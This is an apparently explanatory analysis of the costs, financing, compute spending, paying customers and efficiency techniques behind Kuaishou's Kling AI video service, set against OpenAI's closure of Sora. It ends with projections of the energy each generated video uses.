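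Kling's costs were much higher than its revenue. Kuaishou's *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026) puts Kling's net loss at 0.5 billion yuan in 2024 and 1.9 billion in 2025, when its revenue was about 1.1 billion. Kling therefore spent about 3 billion yuan that year, or roughly $1.2 million a day. If Sora's reported loss is accurate, the two services probably cost similar amounts to run and develop.

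Kling's costs come to about $1.20 per video if spread over 360 million videos, or 72 cents if it made all 600 million of its videos in 2025. Both figures include staff, training and marketing, so generating the average clip should have cost less. But the accounts are unaudited, and they treat Kling as if it had already been a separate company. Its total assets were only 244 million yuan, enough to buy roughly a thousand H100s, so it must have run mostly on chips owned by Kuaishou or cloud companies. Its loss therefore depends partly on how much Kuaishou charged it for computing.

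Kuaishou covered these losses with profits from advertising, live streaming and online shopping. This became harder in the third quarter of 2026, when the company as a whole lost 961 million yuan. Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026) attributed the loss to changes in consumer spending and stronger competition. DoNews also pointed to research spending, which had risen by 42% in a year, with nearly all the increase going to AI training and computing. Revenue fell by about 4 billion yuan while research spending rose by 1.5 billion, so AI probably contributed less to the loss than the fall in revenue did.

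By then Kuaishou had found outside investors to share Kling's costs. Tencent, Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and others agreed in July to invest in Kling, and a $3 billion round closed on 30 October, according to DoNews. The $3 billion would cover about 11 years of losses at the 2025 rate, though Kling's spending has probably risen since then.

The deal valued Kling at $15 billion before the new investment, more than half of Kuaishou's total market value in May. Closing Kling would have meant giving up the most valuable business Kuaishou had built in years. OpenAI had no comparable reason to keep Sora, because it could raise far more money on the strength of ChatGPT and Codex.

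Investors in Kling also took less risk than the price suggests. They can demand their money back plus 8% a year if Kling has not listed its shares by 30 October 2031, and Kuaishou shares the liability, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Kuaishou to Spin Off Kling AI, Seek Up to USD3 Billion*. They would be owed about $4.2 billion on a $3 billion investment after five years.

Kuaishou's shareholders seem to have been less convinced. The shares closed at $2.60 on 20 November, and with about 4.3 billion of them, the whole company was worth about $11 billion. That was less than the $12 billion that its 68% stake in Kling should have been worth at the investors' price.

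### Chips and fleet size

Google and ByteDance could afford a large video service more easily than most companies. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so it doesn't have to pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. ByteDance planned to invest about 200 billion yuan ($29 billion) a year, according to DoNews, nearly eight times as much as Kuaishou.

Kuaishou is the best evidence that a company can offer AI video without huge computing capacity. It planned to invest 26 billion yuan (about $3.8 billion) in 2026, mainly in computing for Kling and its other models, according to Dolphin Research's *Kuaishou (Trans)* (2026). OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Kuaishou's investment buys equipment that lasts several years, but OpenAI clearly had far more compute.

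Sources disagree about how fast Kuaishou's spending was growing. Dolphin Research gives about 15 billion yuan for 2025, with an increase of 11 billion by 2026. 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026) gives 11 billion as the total for 2025, but that figure appears to be the increase, reported as the total by mistake.

The bigger difference was what else each company could do with its chips. OpenAI could probably earn $4 to $7 an hour from a GPU by serving text to customers who were waiting for more capacity. Kuaishou had a coding model, KAT-Coder, but no language product with an audience close to ChatGPT's or Codex's. It would probably have earned much less per GPU-hour by moving Kling's chips to text, so using a GPU for video had a lower opportunity cost at Kuaishou than at OpenAI, even if both paid the same rent.

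This argument applies to Runway too, since video is its main business. It doesn't apply as well to Google and xAI, which also had chatbots and agents to run. The Information wrote in October that both companies had "forged ahead" with video while OpenAI was cutting projects that used a lot of server capacity. Google had the money and chips for video as well as chatbots and agents. xAI was struggling with the cost of Grok Bot in November, but it may have cared more about video than OpenAI did, or found a way to make clips very cheaply.

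Kuaishou bought early to meet its need for compute and had made most of its 2026 investment by the middle of the year, according to 每日经济新闻. Its finance chief, Jin Bing, told analysts that Kling would then get more computing by flexible means such as renting (王, 2026, *可灵将采用租赁等灵活方式采购算力 快手预计后续资本开支压力逐步减轻*). Renting costs less up front but exposes Kling to GPU prices, which had been rising all year.

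Kuaishou limited access to Kling 4.0 at first. In September it offered a faster version, Kling 4.0 Flash, to selected users. It released Kling 4.0 to everyone on 15 October and added API access for businesses on 28 October. A staged release can keep demand within the available capacity, but companies also stage releases to find faults, so this is weak evidence of a shortage. Kuaishou was also expanding access to video, whereas OpenAI closed Sora.

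### Video platforms

Asplund argues that ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou had an advantage because each owns a large video platform. People upload about 1,000 terabytes of new video a day to TikTok, YouTube and Kuaishou's apps. The companies can use this video for training, along with data on what viewers watch. OpenAI instead had to make deals with companies such as Disney and the stock-footage supplier Shutterstock.

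A platform can make a good model cheaper to train, but it doesn't reduce the GPU time needed for each clip. Asplund's argument also relies on the estimate that Sora cost $15 million a day, which was probably far too high.

Kuaishou's results show a more direct benefit. AI has made it much cheaper to produce short dramas, which are serials with brief episodes made for phones. The number of short dramas active on Kuaishou each day rose by more than 350% between January and September 2026, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). Advertising spending by the industry that includes short dramas more than doubled in a year. On the busiest day of the first quarter, advertisers spent more than 20 million yuan on cartoon-style dramas, about seven times Kling's average daily revenue in 2025.

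AI video helped with ordinary advertisements too. By March, AI-generated clips accounted for 10% of spending on short-video ads on Kuaishou. OpenAI had no comparable business that would benefit when people made more clips. It tried to build a video platform from scratch with the Sora app, but closed the app before advertising could bring in much revenue.

But Kuaishou doesn't need to own a video model to get these benefits. DoNews reported that nearly 95% of the short-drama industry used ByteDance's Seedance, so Kuaishou was presumably already earning advertising money from dramas made with a competitor's model. Even with the extra income, its advertising business shrank by 11% in the third quarter.

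Companies can also sell AI video without owning a platform, as Runway and MiniMax do. Owning one gives a company another reason to tolerate losses, and probably better training data.

### Paying customers

Many of Kling's users paid nothing. In December 2025 it had more than 60 million registered creators and 30,000 business customers. Sacra calculated that Kling earned only about $4 a year per creator and inferred that a small group of professionals and businesses provided most of its revenue.

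Kling earned far more per user than the Sora app did. Kling took in about $20 million in December 2025, while people spent about $540,000 in the Sora app. In early 2026 Kling had about 12 million monthly users, and Asplund put Sora's at about 5 million. That is roughly $1.70 a month for each Kling user and 11 cents for each Sora user. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out what OpenAI earned from Sora through subscriptions and its API.

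Kuaishou designed Kling for professional video makers. Kling has a plan for teams of up to 15 people, tools for arranging clips along a timeline, and an editor that can change part of a clip without regenerating the whole clip. According to Kuaishou's first-quarter results, Kling generated hundreds of shots for the American television series *House of David*, including battle scenes. Even several dollars per clip would be cheap for a producer compared with filming a battle.

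Asplund thinks Sora failed partly because it lacked an editor and could only turn a prompt into a finished clip. This is somewhat overstated, because Sora's website had basic editing tools and other software companies could build their own editors around the API. But most people knew Sora as the app, which was for entertainment.

Kling differed from the Sora app most clearly in having professional customers, who explain how it could earn $150 million in a year. Even so, it spent almost three yuan for every yuan it earned in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, its annualized revenue was roughly three times its 2025 revenue, so it would have come close to breaking even if its spending had stayed at the 2025 level. Kuaishou has not said how much Kling spent in 2026, but it was investing heavily in computing that year.

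### Ways to make video cheaper

Some rivals may also have had more efficient models. If the estimate for Veo 3 is right, Google could make a 10-second clip for about 13 cents of GPU time at ordinary rental prices. Kuaishou said in its results for the third quarter of 2025 that Kling 2.5 Turbo had made videos cheaper for creators, and it marketed Kling 4.0 Flash as a faster, better-value version for short dramas and advertisements. But both claims are about what customers pay, and Kuaishou could have lowered its prices without lowering its own costs.

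Companies use several methods to reduce the computation itself. The formula for WAN2.1 gives an idea of how much each could save.

**Distillation** reduces the number of denoising steps by training a new model, called the student, to copy in a few steps what the original does in dozens. A student that needed four passes instead of WAN2.1's usual 100 would do a twenty-fifth of the work, cutting the smaller model's time on an H100 from 410 seconds to about 16. But each step has to remove much more noise, so the student may lose fine detail or handle fast movement badly. The company also has to pay for the extra training before it saves anything.

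**Caching** stores and reuses the many intermediate results that hardly change from one step to the next. Skipping half the model's passes this way would halve the computation, but errors build up in the picture if the software reuses results for too long. Caching also works less well after distillation, because a student model with only four steps changes the picture a great deal at each one.

**Sparse attention** compares each video token with only some of the others. For WAN2.1's 5.4-second clip at 720p, comparing all the pairs takes about 84% of the computation. Skipping 80% of the pairs would therefore cut the total computation to about a third, and skipping all of them would still leave about a sixth. If the model skips pairs that matter, a ball that rolls behind a chair may come out a different color.

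**Lower precision**, or quantization, means storing each number in fewer bits. An H100 can do twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so switching to 8-bit can at most halve the time. Coarser numbers introduce rounding errors, so developers often keep the parts of a model most sensitive to them at higher precision.

If all these savings except caching could be combined in full, a clip would need about 150 times less computation. Estimates for commercial models suggest much smaller gains. For the same clip, Seedance 1.5 appears to need about 3.6 times less computation than WAN2.1 running on research software, and Veo 3 about 12 times less. Because the models differ, these comparisons don't measure the effect of the methods alone. ByteDance and Google may have used some of the savings to run larger models that make better video, or may have found that combining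 several methods damaged the picture too much.

### Longer and sharper clips

Customers who pay for video also want longer clips. Kling 3.0, released in February 2026, could make clips of up to 15 seconds. Kling 4.0 can make 30 seconds at a time, according to ITBear's *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026), a transcript of Kuaishou's third-quarter call with analysts.

By WAN2.1's formula, a 30-second clip at 720p and 24 frames per second takes 3.9 times as much computation as a 15-second one. Kuaishou would have needed to make its model almost four times as efficient in a few months just to keep the cost of its longest clip the same. That would have halved the cost per second of footage, but a customer who joined two 15-second clips would still have used only about half as much computation as one who generated a single 30-second clip.

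Resolution can increase computation even more. Kling 4.0 can produce 4K video, which has nine times as many pixels as 720p. By the same formula, generating a 10-second clip directly in 4K would take about 76 times as much computation. A company can avoid most of this extra computation by generating the video at a lower resolution and enlarging it with a simpler model, and sparse attention can slow the growth in computation for long clips. Kuaishou has not published enough about Kling 4.0 to calculate how much computation its clips need.

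Newer models don't always use less energy to generate the same clip. Jegham and co-authors estimated that Veo 3.1 uses 28% more energy than Veo 3 to generate an eight-second clip at 720p.

Coignion and colleagues modelled how these trends might combine by 2030. In their main scenario, longer and sharper clips alone would raise the energy per video almost 21-fold. Better chips and software would limit the increase to about ninefold, from 24.4 to 214 watt-hours. If clips stayed at today's length and resolution, the same improvements would cut the energy per video by more than half, to 10.2 watt-hours.

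The result depends on how fast the software improves. Coignion and colleagues assume about 10% a year, a figure they call arbitrary. They also tested 30% a year, and the energy per video would still roughly triple. One successful distillation, which reduces the number of steps a model needs to generate a video, could save more energy than four years of improvement at either rate. But a company can't repeat this many times, because a model that already works in four steps has few left to remove.
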